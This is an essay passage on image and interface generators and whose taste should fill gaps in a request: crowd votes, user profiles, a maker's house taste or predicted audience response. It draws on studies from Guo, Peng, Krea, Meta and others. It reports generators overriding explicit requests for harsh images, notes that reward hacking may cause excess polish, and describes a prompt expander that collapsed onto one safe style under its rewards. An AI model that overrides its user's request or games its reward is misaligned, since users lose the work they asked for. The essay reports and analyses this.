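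Guo and colleagues also tested political art, asking for images that criticised war, pollution, inequality and censorship. They named the test "Image New Speak" after the state language in George Orwell's *1984*. When asked to show the horror of war, DanceFlux made a clean picture with a warm mood, which scored 15.0 on HPSv3, the highest of the five images compared. The researchers chose not to measure how critical the images were because they considered any such number subjective, and they published a large set for readers to examine.

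They call the effect a form of censorship, by which they mean any weakening of expression through optimisation, intended or not. Most people use "censorship" for deliberate suppression. A reader who does can reject the label and still accept that a designer who asked for an anti-war poster got something closer to a holiday card.

### Reversed alignment

Guo and colleagues use "reversed alignment" to describe people adjusting to a model, rather than the usual process of fitting a model to people. They describe two loops. In the private loop, a user asks for blur, decay or grief, receives the usual glossy image, and gradually comes to accept gloss as the standard for good work. In the public loop, polished images fill people's feeds and audiences get used to them. Some of those people later become raters, and the next model learns the same preference from their votes.

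Both loops are plausible, but researchers would have to follow people over time to observe either one, and the experiments measured pictures and scores instead. Researchers could test the private loop fairly easily by comparing designers' requests from their first week with a tool to those from their sixth month, to see whether they have stopped asking for things it does badly.

People who favour general tuning argue, among other things, that it keeps users safe and gives them a better experience. Guo and colleagues reply that their argument excludes truly unsafe images, and that a picture showing the horrors of war in order to oppose it is not unsafe. They suspect that much sanitising protects the developer's reputation more than the user. Their experiments can't show this, because a company that didn't care about its reputation could get the same results by tuning on the same votes.

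Another answer is that the average preference is real and most users benefit from it. The researchers accept that the average exists as a statistic, but they compare a generator that overrides requests to a machine that sorts pineapples by the flavour most people like and throws out the sour one a customer ordered. The comparison is an argument against overriding a specific request, but not against using the average as a default, because a customer who orders only "a pineapple" has no complaint about getting a sweet one.

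Users who want ugly images may only need better controls. Negative guidance lets a user name qualities the generator should avoid, such as "sharp" or "beautiful". Guo and colleagues found that it could force a tuned model to produce harsh images, sometimes harsher than Nano Banana's, but only with carefully chosen words and settings. An expert may therefore be able to get past an override that stops everyone else, which puts the extra work on people whose taste is already in the minority.

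Their proposals include a control that lets users set how strongly general preference affects the result. People who want the default could keep it, and a designer could turn the setting down when the tool keeps brightening her sky.

### Eight choices and twenty earlier users

A model that followed every explicit request would still have to fill in whatever the request left out. The crowd's taste is one way to fill these gaps, and personalisation uses the user's own taste instead. This is difficult with a new user, who has given the system nothing to learn from. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), who had earlier built DesignPref, address this problem in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* by describing each new user as a mixture of earlier ones.

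The earlier users are the 20 people who judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. The new paper describes them as ranging from students who had taken one introductory design course to people with design-related jobs. At first, each of them has equal weight. The system shows the newcomer a pair of screens and updates the weights with Bayes' rule, a standard formula for revising probabilities:

new weight = old weight × chance that this earlier user would give the same answer, rescaled so that all the weights add up to 1

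Suppose there are only two earlier users, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5. Shown one pair of screens, A would choose the dark one 80% of the time and B 30%. The newcomer chooses the dark one. Multiplying each user's weight by their probability of making that choice gives 0.40 for A and 0.15 for B. After rescaling so the weights add up to 1, A's is about 0.73 and B's about 0.27.

For each question, the system picks the available pair of screens whose answer it expects to concentrate the weights most. If A and B would both choose the left-hand screen, asking about that pair wouldn't show which of them the newcomer resembles. People who answer differently get different questions. Eight comparisons take two or three minutes.

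To predict the newcomer's choice between two new screens, the system finds the 100 pairs in its records that look most similar. It averages the earlier users' preferences on those pairs, scored from −2 to 2. A preference counts more if the user has a higher weight or the pair looks more similar to the new one. Suppose on one such pair A slightly preferred the dark screen (+1) and B strongly preferred the light one (−2). With equal weights the average is −0.5, which predicts light, but with the updated weights it is about +0.2, which predicts dark.

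Peng and colleagues first tested this on their existing data, treating each of the 20 people in turn as the newcomer. After eight answers, the method correctly predicted 62.05% of choices, against 59.8% for the best rival method. But with no answers, using equal weights, it already predicted 61.12%, so the eight answers added less than one percentage point, or about one more correct prediction among each person's 120 test pairs. Nearly all of the method's advantage over guessing came from taste the newcomer shared with the group.

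A second study tested whether people liked the results. Twelve new users, aged 25 to 32, described the interfaces they like in a few dozen words and made eight comparisons. GPT-5.2 then used the written descriptions to generate 16 versions of each of 20 new screens. The personalised system chose one version, and an AI judge given only the written description chose another. Participants compared these with a version generated from the description without any selection and a screen made without any information about the user.

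The personalised choice won 60.35% of its comparisons, against 50.9% for the AI judge's choice, 47.5% for the unselected version and 41.25% for the generic screen. The researchers repeatedly resampled the participants to see how much the result depended on who took part, and the personalised choice came first in 96.8% of the resamples. It did better than the AI judge's choice on 12 of the 20 screens, so the two were closer than the overall figures suggest.

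The study didn't test the selector with equal weights, a version that had done almost as well on the older data. The 20 earlier users had made 12,000 judgements between them, all on the same 600 pairs, so a selector based on their shared taste might have beaten the AI judge without any information about the person. The study therefore shows that the whole system works for these twelve people, but not how much of the benefit comes from personalisation.

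A small benefit from personalization would fit the earlier results of Maerten and colleagues. Their ratings imply that people preferred images fitted to their own taste over those fitted to a stranger's about 54% of the time. DesignPref's separate models for each designer also gained only a few points.

People's stated tastes in the study didn't always match their choices, which also complicates the argument for the user. Some who said they liked minimal interfaces chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier. Others asked for expressive screens and then rejected those with weak contrast. A general statement of taste is evidently a poor guide to what a person will want in a particular case. An explicit request still carries as much weight, because it concerns the design at hand, but these results suggest that a designer could learn things missing from the written brief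 by asking the client to respond to a few examples.

Personalisation of this kind also can't correct an override, because the system only chooses among screens the generator has already made. If the generator sometimes follows an unusual request, a good selector can find the version where it did, but if all 16 versions come out polished, the user gets the least polished of them.

### Midjourney's profiles and moodboards

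Midjourney has offered personalisation commercially since 2024. Users build a profile by rating images, and the system applies it when they switch personalisation on or add a short code to a request. Building a profile takes a good deal more work than making eight comparisons. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable by 200, though 2,000 will still improve it.

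Moodboards do the same job with images the user selects. Midjourney's *Moodboards* explains that she can upload pictures, link to them or take them from her gallery, and keep several boards with different styles. A setting from 0 to 1000, normally 100, controls how strongly the board affects the result. Whenever she adds or removes an image, the board gets a new code, and the old codes keep working even if she deletes the board.

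These controls come close to what Guo and colleagues ask for, at least for the user's own taste. Midjourney also has a raw mode that, according to its help pages, reduces the flair the system normally adds, so that the wording of the request has more influence. A designer can therefore reduce the company's default style separately from her own profile.

Evidence that the profiles work is mostly anecdotal. The pseudonymous writer gwern rated 5,445 images in about a week in 2024 and could see that the profile helped counter what gwern considered Midjourney's usual look, with many colours and single central figures, often sexualised women. gwern's *Midjourney Personalization Flaws* recommends the feature but calls it inefficient, noisy and crude. One proposed improvement is to choose more informative images for people to rate, as Peng and colleagues' system does with its eight questions.

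### When the profile is wrong

A profile describes a designer's taste at the time she made her choices, and designers' tastes change. Hume describes a reader who preferred Ovid at twenty, then Horace, then Tacitus, and was not wrong at any age. A profile trained on his choices at twenty would have kept offering him Ovid.

Taste appears to be fairly steady over shorter periods. When 13 of the earlier users gave reasons for their choices on DesignPref's most divisive pairs, Peng and colleagues also let them change their answers. The users kept 92.7% of their answers, although seeing them again must have encouraged this. Their reasons were also consistent from one set of screens to another. How often a person stressed readability over polish in one half of the screens correlated at 0.92 with how often they did so in the other half. The correlation was 0.53 for light against dark colours, and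 these figures typically rested on only seven people. But the researchers also saw some users switch sides when a contested pair, or one like it, came up again. They suggest that a person may focus on layout at one moment and colour the next.

Slow changes in a designer's taste are easy to handle if updating her profile takes little effort. Answering eight new comparisons takes a few minutes, and Midjourney's versioned codes let her return to last year's style while she develops a new one. A profile built on thousands of old ratings may be harder to update, since a few dozen new ones could have little effect on it. Changes from moment to moment are harder to handle, because a system that treats every answer as equally firm will record a passing mood as a preference.

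A profile can also keep a designer's taste from changing. If the tool shows her only what resembles her past choices, she rates more of the same, which reinforces the profile. This is the loop of reversed alignment, with her own earlier taste in place of the crowd's. Some research defines success in a way that has the same problem. *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (Abdal, 2026) counts a generator as successful if a judge can't tell its output from something the person might plausibly have made. A picture that would take her work in a new direction could fail that test for that reason.

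*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, an ICML workshop paper, argues that styles such as Impressionism and Cubism were first rejected because they didn't fit the dominant taste of the day. This history supports novelty less than it seems to, since the juries that rejected these styles also rejected plenty of work that never came to be valued. But a designer trying something new needs to see it before she can decide whether it is good.

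The mixture method also can't represent a taste outside the range of its earlier users' tastes. In notes on Midjourney's feature, the blogger thesephist observes that it treats a style as a relation to other people's tastes instead of a list of concrete traits. Peng and colleagues' system does this literally, by representing a newcomer as a weighted mix of its 20 earlier users. If none of them liked crowded, clashing screens, no set of weights will represent someone who does.

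A designer can switch her profile off or borrow someone else's, which partly answers this objection. An older Midjourney help page explains how to apply another user's code, so she can easily see how her request looks with that person's preferences. She has to remember that her profile is there, though, because Midjourney adds it to every request once she turns personalisation on. The profile helps her when it supplies defaults for what she left open. If she asks for clutter and it keeps producing white space, her past choices are overriding her present one, and the argument for letting the user decide counts against the profile. Peng and colleagues did not test requests that contradict a person's earlier choices.

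The most important objection for professional work is that designers often make things for people whose taste they don't share. A designer who loves sparse black-and-white typography may have to design a children's menu or a poster for a pantomime. A tool fitted to her profile would pull every draft towards her own taste, and she would have to work against it. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants what interfaces they liked as users and letting them judge the results for themselves. That suits an app that redraws its screens for each user, but a poster involves a designer, a client and an audience, whose tastes may differ.

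Separate profiles solve part of this. The Decoder reports in *Midjourney adds faster model customization and mood board support* that users can name their profiles and set different defaults for different projects. The theatre's designer could make a moodboard from the company's past posters, or have the director answer the comparisons. She would then be working from the director's taste, which is closer to the job but isn't the brief. The director may like quiet, elegant posters and know that this play needs a loud one. If the brief asks for a loud poster, that request should outrank the director's profile too.

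## The model's maker: a taste chosen on purpose

Briefs and profiles leave gaps, and a new user has no profile at all. What a generator puts in those gaps depends on how its maker tuned it. Many makers tune on votes from large numbers of people, but a maker can instead adopt a house taste, an aesthetic direction that it chooses on purpose. A defender of house taste would reason:

1. Combining many people's preferences produces bland compromises.
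2. A generator has to produce something when a request leaves the look open, so every generator has a default look.
3. A look that someone chose with care serves users better than one that nobody chose.
4. So the maker should choose the default look deliberately and tell users what it chose.

Design studios already work this way. A theatre that hires a studio known for stark typography doesn't expect it to poll the public first, and can look through the studio's portfolio before signing.

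Whether combining preferences produces blandness depends on how tastes divide. When the theatre's raters fell into two camps, their pairwise votes favoured the larger camp's poster, not the middling one. A compromise wins when tastes are more scattered. Suppose four equal groups each love a different kind of poster (woodcut, collage, neon or bare type), and everyone's second choice is a tidy photograph in soft light. The photograph beats each of the others by 75 to 25, because only that poster's own admirers vote against it. If the other posters tie among themselves, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the photograph about 1.1 points above each of them. A generator that originally made all five equally often would, after tuning with a penalty weight β of 1, make the photograph 43% of the time. With β at 0.1, it would make the photograph almost every time.

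Every generator has a default, but that default can consist of several looks. A generator asked for a poster for a winter play could offer a woodcut, a collage, a photograph and a page of type, and let the designer choose. The company Krea argued for a house taste in 2025 but had moved some way towards offering several looks by 2026.

### Krea's account of the "AI look"

Krea runs a website where people make images and video with models from Krea and other companies. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's view that a model tuned on "global" user preference is suboptimal. Krea applied this criticism to aesthetics and exempted goals such as legible text, because they have a right answer and more data from more people helps a model reach it.

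*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on Krea's argument, lists the symptoms of mixing tastes: simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and colours all treated the same way. Krea calls this combination the "AI look". It also blamed the automatic scores that developers use to select training images, and found that the LAION aesthetics predictor favoured women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. Taylor and colleagues later analysed captions and also found that the predictor favoured women.

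Mixed tastes and biased filters are separate causes of too much polish. Only mixed tastes are a reason for a house taste, since a maker could fix a biased filter and keep following the crowd. Reward hacking could also produce too much polish.

Krea's remedy was FLUX.1 Krea, which it released in 2025 with Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX generators. They started from a version of FLUX without the earlier aesthetic tuning. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, Krea first trained the model on fewer than a million images selected to match its own standards, including some made by its earlier model, Krea 1. It then tuned the model on preferences from labellers who understood the look it wanted. If the result looked better, the cause could have been the starting model, the selected images, the choice of labellers or all three.

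Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and reports that it beat earlier open image models in human comparisons and matched the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. This is a company's claim about its own product. Even if accurate, the result is awkward evidence for a house taste, because human comparisons measure general preference, the standard Krea was arguing against. If people in general liked FLUX.1 Krea more, earlier models had failed to give them what they wanted, and a better measure of the crowd's taste might have fixed that. An unusual taste should often lose such comparisons. In the five-poster example, a maker who chose woodcuts would lose to the tidy photograph three times in four.

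In tests by Guo and colleagues, the model followed requests for harsh pictures far more often than a Flux model tuned towards crowd scores. This is some evidence in the model's favour, though the two had different starting points. But it softened harsh pictures when asked to edit them, so a taste chosen by the maker can also override a user's request.

### Krea 2 and the pull towards one look

In *Introducing Krea 2*, Krea (2026) complained that most image models follow complicated requests well but default to a style that is "polished, safe, and nice". The company meant its new model, launched in May, to cover many styles. Its choice of training images reflects this change of aim.

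Lee and colleagues used quality and aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, and did not show the model high-scoring pictures more often. They argue that even an unattractive picture is useful if its caption is accurate, because a model that has learned what a fault looks like can be steered away from it. This should also help a designer who wants the fault. They excluded AI-generated images from this first stage of training because they had found that even a small share biased the results. This was a change from FLUX.1 Krea, whose selected images had included some from Krea 1.

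Krea's own taste comes in later. Lee and colleagues trained separate versions of the model for different visual domains, using a small set of hand-picked, attractive images, and then merged the versions. Merging helped less as training went on because the versions' improvements began to conflict, so even within one company, improving one kind of picture can interfere with improving another.

Krea then used preference data, first from automatically generated pairs and then from people. It collected the human judgements entirely in house, from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks. The report doesn't say how many people took part or what training they had.

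Tuning on these pairs exposed a weakness in direct preference optimisation, which rewards a model for widening the gap between the chosen image and the rejected one. Suppose both images start with a probability of 10%, and tuning lowers the chosen one to 8% and the rejected one to 4%. With the method's β parameter set to 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks the chosen image rises from 50% to 67%, so the training objective improves. But the model has become less likely to make either image, and the lost probability has shifted to images no rater has seen. Lee and colleagues found that this pattern eventually produced visible flaws, and they modified the method to limit it.

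The last stage was reinforcement learning with four rewards: one for aesthetics, one for following the request, one for legible text and one for avoiding errors such as extra fingers. The aesthetic reward had the most influence. It is a Bradley-Terry model, the same kind that model makers fit to crowd votes. Krea had changed whose choices it was fitted to, but still reduced those choices to a single score.

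Optimising for such numbers had its clearest effect on the prompt expander, the language model that rewrites a short request before Krea 2 draws it. Lee and colleagues write that they chose its training examples "not to impose a house style", though they included extra artistic images and leaned slightly towards photography. When they then trained the expander with rewards for the resulting pictures, it could settle into a single safe style that scored well. For example, if golden light scores well, an expander can learn to add it to every request about a winter play.

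Their remedy was a diversity reward. For each request, the expander writes several versions and the generator draws them. A separate vision model, DINOv3, turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar pictures get similar lists. The reward is higher when the lists in a group differ more, so the expander scores better if it steers one version of the winter play towards golden light and another towards a woodcut. Lee and colleagues tried phasing the reward out during training, but the results quickly lost variety once its weight became too small, so they kept it on throughout. They give no figures for the lost variety.

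This finding weakens the argument for a house taste. Krea blamed the "AI look" largely on mixing different people's preferences, yet its expander drifted towards one safe look under rewards Krea chose itself. Liu and colleagues saw variety collapse when they tuned an image generator towards PickScore, a score based on crowd preferences. Optimising hard for a single score seems to narrow the results no matter whose taste it reflects, and a maker who wants variety has to reward it separately. DINOv3's numbers measure how different the pictures look, which may not match the differences a designer cares about.

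Users can also make some choices in Krea 2. They can supply style reference images, set how strongly each one counts and blend several. Krea added moodboards and a way to train a small add-on (a LoRA) that captures a style from a few images. Three sliders, for intensity, complexity and movement, run from −100 to 100. Setting them to 0, which Krea describes as neutral, still leaves Krea's own default in place.

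That default is still strong. Replicate's *Krea 2 is your model for aesthetics* (2026), from a company that hosts the model, advertises a built-in aesthetic that applies wherever a user leaves the style unspecified. The larger version of Krea 2 was tuned less heavily, and Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* describes its pictures as rawer and more flexible. Both are sales descriptions, but they agree with Krea's account that heavier tuning reduces the model's range.

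### What happened to the opinionated model

Krea's next model had a different selling point. In its October 15, 2026 announcement of Krea 3, reproduced in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), the company promises most edits in under eight seconds, at six cents for a large image. Krea calls it a model built for production that "changes only what you ask". That is close to the argument for letting the user decide, and useful to a shop that wants to change the background behind a teapot but keep the teapot the same. Krea still credits the model with Krea 2's eye for style. It has also published a technical report that it says covers the model's architecture, training and data.

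Krea 3 became the website's default image model the next day. In the announcement, Krea told users that they could add style references, but according to its changelog for the same week, software connecting to Krea 3 could not yet use style references or LoRAs. Customers using such software therefore lacked, at first, the controls that had let them replace Krea's taste with their own.

Krea (2026) removed FLUX.1 Krea from its own tools on November 2, a little over a year after its release, and told users to pick another model. In under fifteen months the company had offered one distinctive look, then a wide range of looks, then fidelity to the user's picture. Each may have been a sensible product, but anyone who lets a model's maker decide what looks good should expect its choices to change with its business.

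### A house taste in plain text

Generated interfaces have their own generic look. *Improving Frontend Design Through Skills* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, describes it as the typeface Inter, purple gradients on white backgrounds and little animation. Anthropic attributes this look to training data rather than to raters, because safe choices that offend nobody dominate the web pages a model learns from, and the model reproduces them by default.

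Anthropic's remedy was a short set of instructions that Claude loads when someone asks for an interface. They tell it to choose distinctive typefaces, commit to a colour theme, and use motion and layered backgrounds. This is also a house taste, since many good websites have plain backgrounds and no motion. Unlike Krea's tuning, the instructions leave the model unchanged, and a designer can read them, delete the line about motion or write her own.

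The instructions also show how hard it is to stay distinctive, since banning one cliché can easily produce another. They warn Claude against settling on Space Grotesk, a typeface it tended to choose when told to avoid the usual ones.

### Who gave the company the job?

The most obvious objection to a house taste is that it gives a company authority nobody granted it. Krea claims 30 million users. Not all of them use its own models, but the preferences of an unknown number of employees could affect a lot of other people's work. A magazine editor has similar power, but only over one magazine, and readers can see her name on the masthead.

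A defender can answer that the company already had this power. Makers who follow the crowd still choose the raters, the question and the rule for combining answers, as Christoph Schuhmann did for the LAION predictor. A deliberate choice at least makes someone responsible for the result. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks votes are neutral, but it doesn't show that a company should favour one look, because it could use the same power to offer several.

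In-house raters are also a narrow group. The LAION predictor was criticised for relying on a few dozen keen volunteers, and Krea's panel may be no larger. A small panel is a serious fault in a measure of what people in general like, but a company that declares a house taste doesn't claim to measure that. Lee and colleagues blur this difference when they call their reward a "general aesthetic model". A small panel can also share biases without noticing them. If its members favour attractive faces, as most people seem to, calling the taste the company's own won't help the theatre with a craggy leading actor.

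Disclosure would partly answer both objections if it told users what they were getting. Krea has published far more about its methods, including the failures, than a user could expect, but it has said less about the taste itself. Calling a model "opinionated" doesn't tell users which look it favors, and Black Forest Labs' description of FLUX.1 Krea as realistic, diverse and free of oversaturated textures mostly lists faults it avoids. A designer would learn more from something like a studio's portfolio, showing a hundred plain requests and the pictures they produced, along with the instructions to the raters and some account of who they were.

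A second reply is that companies compete, so a designer who dislikes one company's look can use another's, and no maker's taste binds her. This works only if the makers' tastes differ, but companies that compete for the same people's votes have an incentive to please the same tastes, whatever they say about their own. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) advertises a rise of 14 places in outside rankings, and Lee and colleagues cite Krea 2's place in the top ten of a leaderboard based on people's votes.

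Open weights give designers a stronger safeguard. When a maker publishes a model's internal numbers, other people can run it and tune it to a different taste. Krea released an early version of Krea 2 for this purpose, describing it as diverse and easy to reshape, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a similar base model in October. One self-funded hobbyist has retrained Krea 2 to keep a person's identity the same across edits. That project changed the model's abilities more than its taste, but it shows that one person can retune a model. According to the project's page, *Krea 2 Identity Edit*, businesses with revenue under $1 million a year may use the model commercially, while larger ones need a separate licence. Black Forest Labs also sells licences for FLUX weights to businesses that want to train them on their own visual style.

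Most designers will not retrain a model, but they can use versions that others have retrained, so the freedom to retrain benefits more people than the few who do it. Those few still inherit the maker's decisions about which pictures to train the model on.

The remaining objection is that a well-chosen style can lose value by becoming popular, because the value of a distinctive look depends partly on how few people have it. A studio with a recognisable look works for a limited number of clients and can refuse to design for two rival theatres in one town, whereas a generator serves both theatres and other businesses nearby. If its maker favours film grain and muted colour, the first few posters in that style will stand out, but the fiftieth will look like the rest.

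A maker can respond by changing the look from time to time, as fashion houses do, but that creates a problem for anyone who has built something on the old look. Suppose the theatre's designer had planned a season of posters around FLUX.1 Krea. She could have gone on making matching posters until spring if she had downloaded the weights, but if she had used the model only through Krea's website, she would have had to find another model in November, with half the season still to advertise.

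## The audience: designing to a predicted response

A theatre that loses its image model in mid-season may not mind whose taste the replacement has, as long as the posters bring people in. That attitude points to a different authority, the people a design is for:

1. A client pays for a design because of the effect it should have on an audience.
2. The design succeeds if it has that effect.
3. A model can predict how the audience will respond.
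4. So the model should serve the predicted response, even where the designer or the model's maker would prefer something else.

This gives the theatre a way to settle disputes. If the director wants the moody photograph and the designer wants the flat drawing, they can ask which one will sell more tickets, and neither has to give way on taste. Nobody has to claim better taste than the public, either. But "respond" can mean several things, and the third step of the argument is a factual claim that needs testing.

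### Liking, clicking, buying and being well served

A woman might like the theatre's poster when she passes it, click the same picture online, buy a ticket, and go home glad that she came. Each of these can happen without the others. For example, a father who mistakes the winter play for a pantomime could like the poster, click it and buy two tickets, then regret going because the play is a tragedy and his six-year-old cries through it.

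Clicks and purchases can rise by different amounts. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that picks advertising pictures for Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site. In a month-long live test, its picks raised the click rate by 2.4% compared with an earlier method's, but raised the conversion rate, a measure of buying, by only 0.96%.

The argument also depends on choosing the right audience. For the theatre, this is the few thousand people within reach of the building who might go to a play, not a general crowd of voters.

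### Car buyers at a theme clinic

Carmakers were measuring the tastes of their intended buyers long before image generators existed. In a theme clinic, a company gathers a few hundred likely buyers to rate possible designs, at a cost of $100,000 to $1 million. Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of Product Aesthetics*, tried to predict the ratings from pictures, so that a company could drop weak designs before paying for a clinic.

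Their partner, General Motors, had 178 people rate SUVs for visual appeal from 1 to 5, after screening them for interest in buying one. Two pages of pictures appeared twice, and the researchers dropped 38 people who rated the repeats inconsistently. They trained the model on the average ratings of 203 vehicles, along with 180,000 unrated pictures that taught it what such vehicles look like. On vehicles left out of training, its typical error was 0.37 points, compared with 0.60 for guessing the middle of the scale every time.

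Burnap and colleagues also used the model to generate 25 designs it predicted people would like and 25 it predicted they would dislike. The responses of 181 likely buyers matched these predictions 74% of the time.

These results support the third step of the argument, but only for present taste. The test vehicles came from the same five model years as the training vehicles, and a new General Motors vehicle takes more than three years to develop. The published version, *Product Aesthetic Design* (Burnap, Hauser and Timoshenko, 2023), adds that some generated designs resembled vehicles that reached the market five years after the researchers collected their data. That is encouraging, but it shows that the model anticipated what carmakers would build, which isn't quite the same as what buyers would come to like.

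Burnap and colleagues left the final decision to the design team. Hauser gave one reason in Eastwood's *Artificial intelligence can help design more appealing cars*. He compared the model to a source of ideas for a dressmaker, who won't make exactly what the machine suggests.

Later work has looked for what a single rating leaves out. *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Aerodynamics-Aware Automotive Styling Design* (2025) faults such systems for producing pictures that can't be used for engineering analysis. At the Toyota Research Institute, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Taste*, object that designers can't tell from a preference score which features caused it. They had 2,398 people make 575,520 comparisons among 80 car wheels, asking each time which wheel better represented a word such as "rugged" or "elegant". People found darker wheels more rugged and sportier,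 and several kinds of split spoke more luxurious. A designer asked for a rugged car can choose whether to use that finding.

### Clicks in place of opinions

Ratings depend on what people say, which can differ from what they do. Some participants in Peng and colleagues' personalisation study said they liked minimal screens and then chose dense ones. Researchers don't always separate the two. *DiffAuction* (2026), on generating advertising images, reports a correlation of 0.85 between a model's "click" scores and the average answers of five people, but those people only said how willing they would be to click.

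Meta, which owns Facebook, has data on real clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) uses that data to tune a language model that suggests alternative wordings for an advertiser's text. The model produces text rather than images, but it is the clearest case of tuning on people's behaviour instead of their stated preferences.

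Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues turned these past trials into preference data by marking the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. They then fitted a reward model and tuned the language model in the usual way, adding a penalty for overlong text. Unlike ordinary preference labels, each of these sums up the behaviour of thousands of people who didn't know they were giving feedback.

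The field test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model, AdLlama, or one trained to imitate selected examples. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate, about 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the margin of error is wide and the increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that the advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations could explain part of the higher click rate, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that do best and had more to choose from.

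Tuning a model on audience behaviour can therefore change that behaviour. But Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They also warn that a model tuned for clicks may become less creative or fail to match the tone an advertiser asked for. And a reward model fitted to many advertisers' results learns what gets clicks in general, which may not be what appeals to a small theatre's regulars.

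A later Meta project addressed that last problem by training on one advertiser's own past tests. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) sent 50 versions of a promotional email to 5.1 million people. Staff wrote 10 of them, and a language model guided by a model of past responses wrote the other 40. The best AI version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human one.

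The predictions themselves did badly. The version that the predictive model ranked first finished 43rd. Its top 30 did include five of the six versions that beat the best human email, but 30 versions picked at random would include at least five of them about one time in five. (In fairness, the model had already helped choose the AI versions, so the obviously weak ones were probably gone.)

The AI versions also did well partly because there were more of them. They took the top six places, but they made up four fifths of the emails, so this would happen about a quarter of the time even if they were no better than the human versions. They filled eight of the top ten places, exactly their share. Lee, Samson and colleagues recommend using a predictive model to help fill a list of candidates and a live test to pick the winner. This is sensible, but the final choice then depends on an observed response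 instead of a predicted one, and the theatre doesn't have five million people to test its posters on.

### Shoppers who mark the sleeves

A designer without millions of customers can work closely with a few. In *DesignBridge*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system for fashion designers that collects users' reactions to parts of a garment and uses those reactions to tune an image generator. They began by interviewing three designers and four users. One user said he might reject a shirt as old-fashioned but still like its cuffs, and a vote on the whole shirt would not record that he liked them.

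The researchers first gave the generator a shared vocabulary. With the three designers, they described 3,294 tops from an online shop in nine respects, including collar shape, sleeve length, pattern and material. They then tuned the generator on these pictures and descriptions, so that a request for a particular collar would produce it. A project then has three stages:

- **Framing.** The designer enters a type of garment, a setting and some principles, such as "minimalist". A language model removes features that seem to clash with them, and the designer can put any of them back. The generator makes a first set of designs, which the designer checks.
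- **Collecting preferences.** Each user sees the garments on a virtual model in the chosen setting. She paints over the parts she likes or dislikes, adds comments and judges the whole. The system guesses whether a mark refers to, say, the collar or the pattern, and she can correct it. After ten designs, it shows her five more at a time, choosing those whose reception it finds hardest to predict.
- **Combining.** The designer sees a consensus score for every feature and picks the features for a new design. The designer also reviews the users' marks and removes any that shouldn't count. A second round of tuning uses the liked areas that remain, and the system predicts how much each user will like the results.

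The consensus score favours features that nobody strongly dislikes over features that divide users. For each user and feature, the system computes (likes + 1) / (likes + dislikes + 2). It then takes the geometric mean across users, which for two people is the square root of the product. Suppose one user likes orange all eight times she marks it and another dislikes it all eight times. Their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so orange gets 0.3. If both like purple four times out of eight, purple gets 0.5. An ordinary average would give both colours 0.5, but the geometric mean ranks purple higher. The mean rating similarly favoured the middling poster when the theatre's raters split into two camps.

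Shao and colleagues tested the tuning with three designers and nine users. Participants rated both tuned versions above the original generator on accuracy and consistency, and the version tuned on users' marks satisfied users best. The same users had supplied those marks, so the test doesn't show whether a brand's other customers would agree.

In a larger study, ten designers each worked with three or four users. Half of the groups used DesignBridge and half used a simpler version without the consensus scores or the second tuning. Users judged the designs without wearing or buying the clothes, and those on the full system were more likely to say that the final designs reflected what they had asked for. One called her group's design "a result I can accept and recognize", though not what she liked most. Shao and colleagues count that as a success because they aimed for designs most users would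 accept.

The designers relied heavily on their own judgment as well as the users' ratings. When orange and purple both scored well, one designer chose purple as the better fit for a casual summer theme. Another found users evenly split over a V-neck, read their comments and removed the design, so that the generator wouldn't combine formal necklines with short sleeves. The removal tool is useful for correcting marks that the system has misread, but here the designer used it to decide which half of the audience to follow. By the second round of tuning, the record of users' preferences partly reflected the designer's choices about which ones to keep.

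### A thousand simulated people

Finding even four suitable users takes time, and a designer may want an audience's view before having anything to show. *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026) offers a simulated audience of 1,000 people. Each is a language model playing a character with an invented life story and an age, income and other details based on US census data. The designer chooses some characters and writes a brief and interview questions. Each character answers in keeping with its story, generates a picture from its answers, criticises the picture and revises it up to five times. The designer gets one proposal from each character.

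Sixteen creative professionals, with nearly eight years of experience on average, tried FocusGen after doing the same task with their usual AI tools. Several said it gave them ideas they wouldn't have had otherwise. For a coffee festival poster, for example, a character with an engineering background proposed a caffeine molecule. Choi and colleagues don't treat the study as a fair comparison with the other tools, because everyone used FocusGen second and it produced 20 to 30 pictures at once.

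The argument for the audience requires the characters to respond as real people would, not just to supply fresh ideas. Choi and colleagues say they have not tested whether the characters' preferences match those of the groups they represent, or whether a real person prefers pictures made from her own profile to pictures made from someone else's. When 27 real people supplied their own details and preferences, their rankings of the resulting pictures correlated at only 0.26 with those of their simulated counterparts, which could easily be due to chance. Pictures based on simulated people's answers were also less varied than pictures based on real people's.

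A simulated audience could mislead a designer. When two participants designing a mascot for a beauty fair changed the gender of their simulated audience, robots appeared among the proposals, and the participants were delighted. Choi and colleagues note that the robots may come from a stereotype in the language model, and that a tool that rewards surprise makes stereotypes attractive. Another participant praised FocusGen as a way to learn how people think without doing user research. The researchers explicitly reject that reading and recommend the tool for widening a designer's options before real people see them.

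### An ugly chair and an ugly car

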